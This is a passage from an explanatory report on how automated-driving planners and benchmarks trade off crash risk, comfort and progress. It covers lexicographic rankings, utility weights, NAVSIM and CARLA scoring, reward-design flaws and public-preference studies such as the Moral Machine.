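At any given risk x, more discomfort is worse, so f(x, 0) is less than f(x, 1), and some fraction lies between them. At any higher risk x′, even a perfectly comfortable trajectory must score higher, so f(x′, 0) is greater than f(x, 1). The gaps for different risks therefore never overlap, and each level of risk has a fraction of its own. But all the fractions can be numbered in a list, while the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot, so there are too few fractions for every level of risk to have one. Therefore f cannot exist.

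Software can apply ranked rules by comparing two lists of numbers entry by entry. Ranked rules are harder to use with methods that need a single score. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) points out that for any two trajectories, a large enough weight on the higher-ranked rule puts them in the right order, but in general no finite weight works for every pair.

Large weights can reproduce a strict ranking if the quantities come in steps. Suppose the planner rounds risk to the nearest 0.01 and discomfort runs from 0 to 1. In the score W × risk + discomfort, any W above 100 ranks risk strictly first, because the smallest difference in risk then outweighs the largest difference in discomfort. For rules that a car either keeps or breaks, *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of lower-ranked rules.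 Four rules in strict order have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking the other three together (7). But if a collision rule can only be kept or broken, a light touch counts the same as a fatal crash. Some driving benchmarks instead use a veto, which cuts the whole score to zero after a collision, as the next section explains.

If risk is continuous and W is a million, the largest gain in comfort can still outweigh a difference in risk of less than one in a million. Risk estimates are far too inaccurate for that to matter in practice. The numerical instability that Gerdes and Thornton describe is a bigger problem. Penlington and colleagues address it by starting with moderate weights and gradually shrinking those of the lower rules while the planner improves the trajectory.

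### Agreement with people's choices

Chang and colleagues tested a ranked set of rules on the Reasonable Crowd dataset, in which people chose between pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic scenarios. Rules that directly affect safety came first, followed by keeping to the correct parts of the road, leaving enough clearance, driving predictably and taking precautions. The ranking matched the majority preference in 80.9% of comparisons. A typical annotator agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. A machine-learning model trained on such choices did only slightly better than the ranking, at 82.3%.

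The researchers left out comfort and progress because of limits in the data. They argue that including them would not have lowered the agreement, because both rank last. But this assumes that people do rank them last, which a test of the ranking should check and this one could not.

Allowing a different ranking in each scenario raised agreement to about 86%, although some of that gain probably came from fitting the rankings to the same choices used to measure agreement. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The standard rulebook ranked swerving to give them more room above keeping course, but most people wanted the car to keep its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Agreement also depended on how the rules were defined. When the researchers checked only whether the car's centre, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road,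 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed and agreement fell to about 79%.

Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, compared ranking three criteria by priority with adding them up. They showed 21 people pairs of trajectories in seven scenes drawn from above, and collected 146 votes. Their ranking considers collisions and driving on the pavement first, then the distance left to the destination, then the length of the path. It matched 84.9% of the votes, while a sum that gave the three criteria equal weight matched 65.1%.

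This gap is weak evidence that rankings work better than sums in general. The equal-weight sum lost because it produced ties in four of the seven scenes, and the researchers counted each tie as half right. In all four, path length favoured one trajectory and one of the other criteria favoured the other. A sum that gave path length even slightly less weight than each of the other criteria would have broken every tie the same way as the ranking, and so would also have matched 84.9%. The study also could not show that people put safety before progress, because the two never favoured different trajectories, so reversing their order gave the same result.

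Few of the cases in either study involve unavoidable harm. In Pohl and colleagues' study, whenever one of the two trajectories hit somebody, the other avoided the collision. Even so, 7 of 20 people chose the trajectory that hit a cyclist, probably because the cyclist was hard to see in the drawing. High agreement on such cases shows that people prefer not to crash, but gives no reason to expect them to accept the same ranking when every option hurts someone.

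People may also care about more than rules and outcomes. In *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, Cecchini and Dubljević apply the agent–deed–consequence model, which combines virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. For automated driving, its three components are driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk. According to *Morality on the road*, the model predicts approval when all three are good, as when a careful ambulance driver obeys the rules and the patient recovers, and disapproval when all three are bad. Judgements are harder to predict when the components conflict, as they often do when a crash is unavoidable. For example, a carefully driven car might be able to reduce the harm only by crossing into another lane. The model does not supply the weights or ranking that a planner would need to settle such a case.

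## Putting safety and comfort into one score

A planner that adds up its considerations needs a weight for each. So far, the three-trajectory example has included only the risk of injury. Real planners also score comfort and progress, and if they still count these terms when a crash is unavoidable, the terms can determine who gets hurt.

### What the comfort and progress terms measure

Passengers feel acceleration as a push and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, as a jolt. A common comfort term adds up the squared jerk over the trajectory:

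J_comfort(u) = ∫ j(t)² dt,

where j(t) is the jerk at time t. If a car takes one second to build up to gentle braking at 2 m/s², the jerk is 2 m/s³ and the cost is 4. If it takes a fifth of a second to build up to emergency braking at 8 m/s², the jerk is 40 m/s³ and the cost is 1,600 × 0.2 = 320, or 80 times as much. Squaring works well in normal traffic because it makes the planner spread each change of speed over time. But it also makes an emergency stop very expensive, so a weight that engineers tune on normal trips may discourage the hard braking that a pedestrian depends on.

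Progress is hard to measure, even with an obvious choice such as the share of the route that the car has covered. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compare a taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both cover the same share of the route on average, but they would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

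### When adding attributes makes sense

Multiattribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book, explains when someone can combine unlike goals into one number. The decision-maker divides a broad aim into narrower objectives and picks a measurable attribute for each, such as jerk for comfort. A utility function u_i then rescales each attribute from 0 for its worst level to 1 for its best. In the simplest case, the overall utility is

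U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + k_m u_m,

where m is the number of attributes and the weights k₁ to k_m add up to 1.

The weights come from trade-offs that the decision-maker would accept. For example, an analyst might ask what extra risk of serious injury would cancel the benefit of replacing the roughest possible ride with the smoothest. If the answer is one in a million, the difference between the two rides gets a millionth of the weight of a serious injury that is certain to happen. Asking whether safety is "more important" than comfort makes sense only if the question specifies how much of each is at stake.

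Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua applied this approach to automated driving in *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* (2021). They built a general tree of objectives, proposed attributes and utility functions for it, and tested the result in a simulation. Governments, manufacturers and passengers can each adapt the components to their own ethical views. The method makes a stakeholder's trade-offs explicit and consistent, but it does not determine whose trade-offs a car should follow.

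The theory also shows when a plain sum is wrong. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of a smooth ride that arrives safely or a rough ride that ends in a crash. Another gives an even chance of a rough ride that arrives safely or a smooth ride that ends in a crash. Both offer a 50% chance of arriving safely and a 50% chance of a smooth ride, so any weighted sum rates them as equally good. Someone who does not care how smooth a ride was if it ended in a crash will prefer the first gamble, and no weighted sum can represent that preference.

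A more general formula for two attributes includes their product. If s is safety and c is comfort, both from 0 to 1, and comfort is worthless after a crash, it becomes

U = s · [k + (1 − k)c].

The safety score s now multiplies all the other terms, so U is zero whenever s is zero. The driving benchmark NAVSIM, discussed below, uses a formula of this form.

### A sum over attributes is not a sum over people

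A planner's weighted sum of safety, comfort and progress combines attributes of a trip, so it differs from a utilitarian calculation, which adds up people's welfare, although both are sums. Harsanyi's theorem leads to a weighted sum of different people's utilities and therefore doesn't support a weighted sum of jerk and distance.

A completely selfish passenger could use the same formula, with terms only for their own safety, comfort and arrival time. A stickler for rules could add a heavily weighted term for staying in the lane, which is not part of anyone's welfare. Neither would be a utilitarian. The additive form shows only that the planner trades some of one thing for enough of another.

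To make the sum utilitarian, engineers would have to change what the terms measure. The comfort term would have to add up the discomfort of every person who feels a jolt, so the same jolt would count 40 times as much in a bus with 40 passengers as in a car with one. It would also have to include the fright of a cyclist whom the car passes too closely and the jolt to a driver behind who has to brake. Most comfort terms cover only the motion of the automated car. Engineers would also have to set the weight according to how bad discomfort is compared with injury, rather than tune it until the ride felt right.

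Fairness-based rules have a similar problem with the formula. Maximin requires knowing how each person fares, and a single number for comfort or progress does not show whose comfort or progress it measures. Duties do not fit the formula well either, because enough comfort can outweigh any breach that the formula scores as a penalty.

A utilitarian still has to count discomfort, because it is bad for people. The disagreement is about how much it should count.

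### The exchange rate in the example

Suppose the three trajectories have discomfort scores of 0.6 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.0 for C. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example, but the order is plausible because B and C combine braking with a swerve. The planner minimises

S(u) = R(u) + w · D(u),

where R is total risk, D is discomfort and w is the weight on discomfort.

| | A: brake in lane | B: swerve towards the cyclist | C: swerve into the barrier |
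|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.324 | 0.210 | 0.235 |
| Discomfort | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Score, w = 0.1 | 0.384 | 0.300 | 0.335 |
| Score, w = 0.38 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Score, w = 0.5 | 0.624 | 0.660 | 0.735 |

B has 0.114 less risk than A and 0.3 more discomfort, so the two tie at w = 0.114 / 0.3 = 0.38. Above that weight, the car brakes in its lane and probably hits the pedestrian, because the swerve would be less comfortable. In 1,000 repetitions, braking would seriously injure about 114 more people than swerving. A utilitarian could accept this only if 1,000 slightly smoother manoeuvres were worth as much as avoiding those injuries.

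No engineer would choose such a trade-off deliberately, but one could arrive at it by setting w based on how the car behaves in normal traffic, where trajectories differ only slightly in risk and a large w may do no visible harm. The one-in-a-million answer from the earlier interview would put w at 0.000001, and a weight of 0.38 is 380,000 times larger.

If the discomfort score for C includes the sudden stop at the barrier, the planner penalizes that stop twice, once as a risk of injury and again as discomfort. Knox and colleagues list such overlaps among the common flaws in scoring formulas for driving.

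The planner switches trajectories at w = 0.38. Raising the weight from 0.379 to 0.381 increases the pedestrian's risk from 0.015 to 0.315, although the two trajectories have the same score at w = 0.38. Some jump is unavoidable when a planner picks the best of a few separate options, because a small change in its weights can switch it from one option to another.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, found such jumps in an everyday case. Their framework, developed at Delft University of Technology, scores a trajectory by how well it matches the reasons of several "agents". In the test case, an automated car is behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where double solid lines forbid overtaking. The policymaker cares about lane rules and the driver about time. The cyclist cares about having enough room and not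 having a car close behind for long. The score is

S(T) = B(w) · Σ w_i S_i(T),

where S_i(T) is how well trajectory T satisfies agent i, w_i is that agent's weight, and B(w) is a factor that shrinks as the weights become less equal.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind the cyclist scored worst. Small changes to the weights were enough to switch the preferred trajectory to a wide overtake or to staying behind. The factor B(w) is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone, but it has the same value for every trajectory, so it cannot change which one scores best unless it falls to zero and makes them all tie.

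The Delft formula is closer to utilitarianism than a sum of risk and comfort is, because it assigns its weights to people. But the policymaker has no welfare at stake on that road. The result also depends on how the researchers modelled satisfaction. They set by hand how quickly the driver loses patience and how much the policymaker minds a crossed line, and different settings could have made another trajectory come out best at equal weights.

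### Can small comforts outweigh a life?

If w is small but not zero, enough comfort still outweighs a serious injury. Philosophers have debated this kind of trade-off for decades, though not about cars.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is suffering very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones however many people are watching. On his view, a principle has to be justifiable to each person, so the objections to it have to be compared one person at a time. No viewer could complain as strongly about missing 15 minutes of football as Jones could about being left in agony.

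Alastair Norcross defends the opposite conclusion in *Comparing Harms*, a 1997 article about headaches and human lives. One of his arguments uses a chain of comparisons. In a driving version, one death is less bad than a very large number of people each losing a leg, one lost leg is less bad than a very large number of broken legs, and so on down through bruises to slight jolts. If every step holds and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, some number of slight jolts is worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step fails or deny that the comparisons carry over.

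Norcross also points to speed limits. A lower national limit would save many lives, but most people oppose one because it would be inconvenient. They seem to accept that many small conveniences can outweigh some deaths.

The speed-limit argument is strong for ordinary driving but weak for emergencies. Most people who benefit from a higher limit also bear some of the extra risk, and each of them might reasonably accept a tiny risk for shorter journeys. Scanlon can agree, since he allows risky activities if people take reasonable care. In the three-trajectory example, however, the occupant gets the smoother ride while the pedestrian bears a risk of about one in three, which nobody would accept for a stranger's comfort.

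Governments put a price on small risks when they decide which safety measures to fund. According to Knox and colleagues, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. This figure would follow if 100,000 people were each willing to pay $116 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, since together they would pay $11.6 million and on average one of them would be saved. The figure does not mean that anyone would accept $11.6 million in exchange for certain death.

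The same method puts a dollar value on comfort. If a passenger would pay $5 to avoid a hard stop, a planner should accept one extra death only in return for avoiding 2.3 million hard stops. The exchange rate in the example values comfort far more highly. Even if a serious injury counted for only a hundredth of a death, or $116,000, choosing A over B would value one slightly smoother manoeuvre at about $13,000 (0.114 × $116,000).

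Knox and colleagues suggest going further and measuring every attribute in money, as the change in expected net profit across everyone affected. That would remove the need for arbitrary weights between metres, seconds and injuries. But it would not make the score utilitarian, because willingness to pay depends on income. A rich passenger might pay $50 to avoid a hard stop and a poor cyclist only $2, even if both dislike it equally.

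### A threshold for risk

The Munich planner limits the trade-off by considering comfort and progress only while it has a valid trajectory. A trajectory is invalid if its risk exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, R_max. If every trajectory's risk exceeds R_max, or no trajectory is free of collisions, the planner considers only risk until a valid trajectory is available again.

Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the limit with a car behind a cyclist. Overtaking would be quicker, but its risk is above R_max, so the car stays behind. They compare R_max to speed limits and rules on following distance, which already balance risk against traffic flow without giving the accepted risk as a number. They leave the value of R_max open and want society to debate it.

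In the three-trajectory example, the effect of the switch depends on the risk limit, R_max. Suppose the limit applies to each person's risk, while the planner compares trajectories by total risk. The highest individual risks are 0.315 in A, 0.180 in B and 0.220 in C. With a limit of 0.1, no trajectory is valid, so the planner considers only risk and chooses B. With a limit of 0.2, only B is valid. With a limit of 0.25, C is also valid, but B is better on both risk and comfort. Comfort can lead the planner to choose A only if the limit is above 0.315, which would mean accepting a 31.5% chance of serious injury. Any sensible limit therefore prevents the bad result in the table above, whatever the comfort weight.

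The switch resembles a lexicographic order only above the limit. Below it, the planner still trades risk against comfort at the rate implied by the weights. If R_max were 0.01, the planner could accept a risk of 0.009 instead of 0.001 for a smoother ride. The limit caps the risk the planner can accept for comfort on any one trajectory, but it does not set a fair trade-off between the two, and small risks add up over millions of trips.

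Setting R_max very low would not solve this. Often no trajectory would then be valid, and the planner would choose by risk alone, which could leave the car stationary in traffic. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A sharp limit also makes the planner sensitive to errors near it, because a slight overestimate of risk is enough to drop comfort and progress from the decision.

### Comparing a crash with staying parked

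In 2021, Knox and colleagues examined the reward formulas researchers used to train driving software by reinforcement learning. They reviewed 19 publications and studied 10 of them closely. For nine of those 10, they could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine formulas gave a higher reward to the drive that ends in a crash, though almost everyone would rather leave the car parked.

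A combined score can rank a trip that ends in a crash above staying parked if the reward for progress is larger than the penalty for crashing. Suppose a formula gives up to 100 points for progress and subtracts 10 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway through its trip scores 50 − 10 = 40 points, while a parked car scores 0.

To test the other two formulas, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before the formula ranked staying parked above driving. If G is the total reward, the indifference point is the probability of success p that solves

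G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Suppose the penalty in the invented formula is 1,050 instead of 10. A crash halfway then scores −1,000, a successful trip 100 and a parked car 0. The equation becomes 0 = 100p − 1,000(1 − p), so the break-even probability of a successful trip is p = 10/11. A car that crashed on fewer than one trip in 11 would score higher on average than a parked car. If each trip is 10 km, the break-even rate is one collision every 105 km (ten full trips and half of an eleventh). To require 500,000 km between collisions, the designer would have to score a crash at about −5 million points.

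Knox and colleagues compared the nine published formulas with rough estimates for American drivers. Even the strictest formula would have allowed software that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The estimate for drunk teenagers is crude because it just multiplies the ordinary crash risk by 37, but an error in it could hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

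Researchers kept the crash penalties in these formulas small because software that is still learning crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that training could start with software that already drives reasonably well, or with a small penalty that grows to its proper size as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described how they set their weights had used trial and error, adjusting the formula until the software drove acceptably.

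The survey covered research in simulators, not the software of cars on public roads. Much of that research has since moved from formulas that each team invents to shared benchmarks with standard scores. The score of one benchmark, NAVSIM, passes the parked-car test, but the main score of another, CARLA, does not.

### NAVSIM's collision veto

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests driving software on recordings of real traffic. The software sees the camera images from one moment and plans four seconds of driving. A simulator then carries out the plan and scores it with the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

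PDMS = NC · DAC · (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12.

The benchmark's formula is named after a planner that won a 2023 competition. *DriveFuture* (2026) describes that planner as generating candidate trajectories and driving the one with the highest score, so the formula began as a way of choosing trajectories.

A second version of the benchmark, by Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, uses an extended score:

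EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16.

| Term | What it measures | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No at-fault collision | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| DAC | Staying within the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| DDC | Driving in the permitted direction | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| TLC | Obeying traffic lights | 0 or 1 |
| TTC | Keeping a safe time to collision | 0 or 1 |
| EP | Progress compared with a reference planner | 0 to 1 |
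| LK | Keeping near the middle of the lane | 0 or 1 |
| C, HC, EC | Comfort, measured in different ways | 0 or 1 |

Both scores were still in use in November 2026, when *ReactDrive* (2026) reported PDMS with its default weights and *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) used EPDMS.

The terms in front of the fraction multiply it, so if any of them is 0, the whole score is 0, however smooth and quick the drive was. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) explain in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, and 0.5 after one at-fault collision with a static object such as a traffic cone. A collision is at fault if the car hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or hits something with its side while in an intersection or across several lanes. Cao and colleagues chose to multiply because most of the terms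 are either 0 or 1 and a collision should have a large effect on the result.

The veto prevents comfort from compensating for a crash, but like any pass-or-fail rule, it is useless for choosing between crashes. Every at-fault crash with a person scores 0. If the predicted collisions in the three-trajectory example happen, A scores 0 because the front of the car hits the pedestrian, and B scores 0 because the car hits the cyclist while it is between two lanes. C can score above 0 because the barrier is a static object, provided that no corner of the car leaves the drivable area. If a corner does, all three trajectories score 0.

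The lower penalty for static objects makes sense for a traffic cone, but, like Gerdes and Thornton's three rules, it does not account for the injury that hitting a barrier can cause the occupant.

NAVSIM leaves most unavoidable crashes out of its test, and it was not designed for them. It excludes every scene in which the human driver's own trajectory scored below 0.8, partly to filter out labelling errors and partly to ensure that each scene has an acceptable solution. A scene in which the human driver had an at-fault crash with a person would score 0 and be excluded.

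The second version adds a filter that ignores any violation the human driver also committed in the same scene. This is reasonable when both the software and the human driver cross a line to get round a parked van. But if the human driver had caused a crash, the software could cause one too and still get the full score for avoiding collisions. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, because human driving is not always safe.

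Comfort makes little difference in the first version. The human drivers passed the comfort test in 99.9% of the scenes, and a simple program that kept a constant speed and direction passed in all of them. Because the test is pass or fail, a car that exceeds the limits on acceleration or jerk loses at most 2/12 of its score, however hard it brakes. The penalty for an emergency stop is therefore small and fixed, unlike under the squared-jerk formula.

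*NAVSIM* also reports that giving equal weights to the terms in the fraction left the top three entries in its 2024 competition in the same order. This is consistent with the Delft result, because a ranking of competitors averages over thousands of scenes, where many switches between trajectories can cancel out even though a single switch matters to a particular cyclist.

The parked-car test gives a mixed result. A car that safely stays where it is makes no progress but can earn the points for safety and comfort, which gives it a PDMS of 7/12, or 0.58. A crash with a person scores 0, so PDMS ranks the two correctly. A perfect drive scores 1, so the indifference point is p = 7/12. Software that crashed in just under five of every 12 scenes and drove perfectly in the others would therefore have a higher average than a car that never moved. For EPDMS the figure is five in 16. Because both scores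 run only from 0 to 1, they cannot make a crash thousands of times worse than a missed trip.

### What CARLA's penalties imply

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard, on which software drives whole routes instead of four-second scenes. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor P. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies P by a fixed number:

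P = Π p_j^(n_j),

where n_j is the number of infractions of type j and p_j is the factor for that type. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, in force since March 2025, replaces this with

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c_j n_j),

where c_j is a coefficient for each type. The exchange rate between two infractions is log p_i / log p_j in the old version and c_i / c_j in the new one.

| Infraction | Old factor p | Number equal to hitting one pedestrian | New coefficient c | Number equal to hitting one pedestrian |
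|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 1.36 | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 1.94 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 3.11 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

Under the old rules, running two red lights on an empty road scored slightly worse than hitting a pedestrian (0.49 against 0.50). Under the new rules, it takes three red lights to score worse. Under both, hitting two static objects scores worse than hitting one pedestrian. CARLA's penalties rank the infractions in a sensible order of severity, but the differences between the penalties are far too small to reflect how bad each infraction is.

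Both versions also subtract fewer points for each additional victim, whereas a utilitarian would count every victim equally. Hitting one pedestrian lowers the score for a completed route from 100 points to 50. Hitting a second subtracts another 25 points under the old rules and about 17 under the new ones. The tenth subtracts only about 0.1 points under the old rules and 0.9 under the new ones.

CARLA changed the formula because entrants found they could score higher by stopping partway. Suppose a car runs one red light in every tenth of the route. Under the old rules, its score is 10 × 0.7 = 7 after one tenth, 10.3 after three tenths and only 2.8 at the end, so it scores highest by stopping at 30%. Under the new rules, its score rises from 7.1 after one tenth to 20 at the end, so it scores highest by finishing.

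This solves the problem for the competition but creates another. Under the new formula, a car that commits infractions at a steady rate always raises its score by driving farther, whatever the infractions are. If it hits one pedestrian in each tenth of the route, it has 5 points after the first pedestrian and about 9 after the last. Under the old formula, continuing after the first would not have raised its score.

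CARLA's score also fails the parked-car test in both versions. A car that never moves completes none of the route and scores 0, while one that hits a pedestrian halfway and goes no further scores 50 × 0.5 = 25. This may be harmless when the score is used to rank competitors, who all have to drive, but it would be dangerous if the score were used as a training goal for software that can choose whether to drive.

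### Planners trained on the scores

Researchers now use benchmark scores in training as well as in testing. For *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the NAVSIM simulator score each of 8,192 possible four-second trajectories in every training scene. This produced more than 800 million scored trajectories across about 103,000 scenes. Their network learns which trajectories go with which scores, then generates trajectories that should score highly in a new scene. A separate selector predicts the individual terms of each candidate's score and picks the best candidate.

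Software trained on a score cannot learn distinctions that the score leaves out. Every at-fault crash with a person has a PDMS of 0, so the score does not teach the network to prefer a mild crash to a severe one. Li and colleagues noticed that a single score is too coarse, so they also gave the network the separate terms and the predicted time to a collision at each moment. These additions help the network estimate how close a trajectory comes to a crash, but not who would be hurt or how badly.

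They also found that the best-scoring trajectories tend to lie close to the limit of what is safe. When they only set a higher target score, the network produced more aggressive trajectories that made more progress but were less safe. The more detailed timing information reduced this problem, as did adding a little random noise to the scores during training.

When Li and colleagues gave the time to collision more weight in the selector, the share of scenes with a safe margin rose from 96.0% to 97.1% and the progress score fell from 90.1 to 88.0. The overall PDMS changed by no more than 0.3 points, so two planners with almost the same total score can differ noticeably in how much risk they take to make progress.

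The selector also weakens the veto. In a simulation, NC is 0 after a crash with a person. Before acting, a planner can only predict NC, usually as a number between 0 and 1 that behaves much like a probability. Li and colleagues multiply the predicted vetoes by the sum of the predicted terms for progress, time to collision and comfort, each with a weight of 1. Suppose one trajectory has a 1% chance of an at-fault crash, which lowers both NC and the time-to-collision term to 0.99, and full marks for everything else. It scores 0.99 × 2.99 = 2.96. A trajectory with no chance of a crash but a tenth less progress scores 2.90. The selector picks the first, which gets slightly further along the road but has a 1% chance of a crash within four seconds.

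## What surveys and simulators show people prefer

Engineers could base a planner's weights on what the public wants instead of tuning them until the car drives well. That would require knowing how people think a car should behave when a crash is unavoidable. Researchers have studied this with questionnaires, an online game and driving simulators. Nearly all the evidence consists of stated preferences, meaning what people say or choose in hypothetical situations, not choices with real consequences.

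### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. In the second, with 451 people, the number of pedestrians ranged from 1 to 100. On average, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved. The 23% figure is compatible with utilitarianism, since one person dies either way.

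The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car with someone else, in some cases a family member. On average, they still rated the sacrifice on the moral side of the scale. But when they rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car, the median was 19 for a car that minimised deaths and 50 for one that always protected its passengers. Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma, because people want others to have cars that minimise deaths but are tempted to buy a protective one for themselves.

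The gap was smaller in the fourth survey, which changed the question by asking 267 people to divide 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for other people and 33 as a car to buy themselves.

A law that required every car to minimise deaths would remove the temptation, but it might also discourage people from buying automated cars. In the sixth survey, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying one was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could then cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying a safer technology. In the invented example from the section on total harm, this happens once about 1% of drivers refuse to switch.

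The survey probably overstates the resistance. Participants had just imagined the car killing them, in some cases with their child beside them, whereas a real buyer would also think about price and convenience and might never consider such a crash. The researchers describe the answers as early public feeling about a new issue.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study of this kind used the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. In each dilemma, a car has to kill one of two groups of one to five characters, and the visitor chooses which. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

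A session contains 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six factors, with two dilemmas each: sex, age, fitness, social status, the number of characters, and whether they are humans or pets. Every dilemma also varies three more factors at random. These are whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Because the factors vary independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one while averaging over the others. For age, the effect is

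Δ = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old),

the difference between the probabilities of sparing younger and older characters. Its value was 0.49. Since one of the two groups always dies, visitors spared the younger group in about 75% of cases and the older group in about 25%.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had a moderate preference for sparing people who were crossing legally, and weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Some results make poor moral guidance, such as visitors sparing executives more often than homeless people and dogs more often than criminals.

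Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their nine preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one contains Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also favoured women and fit characters more strongly. Participants from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally, and those from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

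The Moral Machine website rescales each preference so that the weakest of 117 countries gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the website's scores for sparing more people as 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0 for Japan. Japan had the weakest preference of the 117 countries, but its score does not show that Japanese visitors were indifferent to the number of deaths.

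The visitors chose to take part, and most of those who described themselves were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Reweighting the American answers to match the US population did not change the direction or order of the effects, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. This corrects for age, sex, income and education, but not for other ways people who play a game about self-driving cars may be unusual.

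An average effect also does not show how many people share a preference. A value of 0.49 could result from everyone leaning moderately towards the young, or from 49% of decisions being made by people who always spared the young and the rest by people who ignored age.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

A visitor to the Moral Machine who thinks that sex should not matter still has to choose whether the car kills the man or the woman. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this forced choice creates preferences that people would reject as a policy. They divided 2,352 people from the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to say which of two kinds of people a car should save, and its answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. The other group could also say that the car should treat both kinds equally.

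The option to treat people equally changed the results greatly. In the group that had to favour one sex, 87.7% would save women. In the group that could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally, and about 80% wanted the same for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every factor except the number of people.

In a reply published alongside the criticism, the Moral Machine researchers objected that the first two answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording in a second study, which lowered support for equal treatment by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions.

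The objection matters more for some factors than for others. With the more neutral wording, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore sex, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status, but 53.1% wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law.

The reply also reported new data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had set a slider for each factor after making their 13 choices. The middle position, which expressed indifference, was the most common for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, number or obeying the law. These data do not settle the dispute, because each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, and users who wanted equal treatment had to move it away from that estimate. Almost all users moved at least one slider, but the starting points could still have influenced where they stopped.

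Both methods therefore suggest that most people do not want a car to consider sex, fitness or status, even though forced choices reveal preferences about them. The results for age are harder to reconcile. Respondents can have ignored age in at most about half of the Moral Machine decisions, because otherwise the effect could not have reached 0.49. That is well below the 80% who chose equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's first study.

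The answers to the two questions also give engineers different information. A choice of equal treatment means leaving a factor out of the score and basing the decision on the others, but it does not specify whom the car should hit. In a third study, Bigman and Gray offered 993 people a choice between two cars. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car had to swerve, while the other's also depended on age, sex and status. Almost 90% chose the first.

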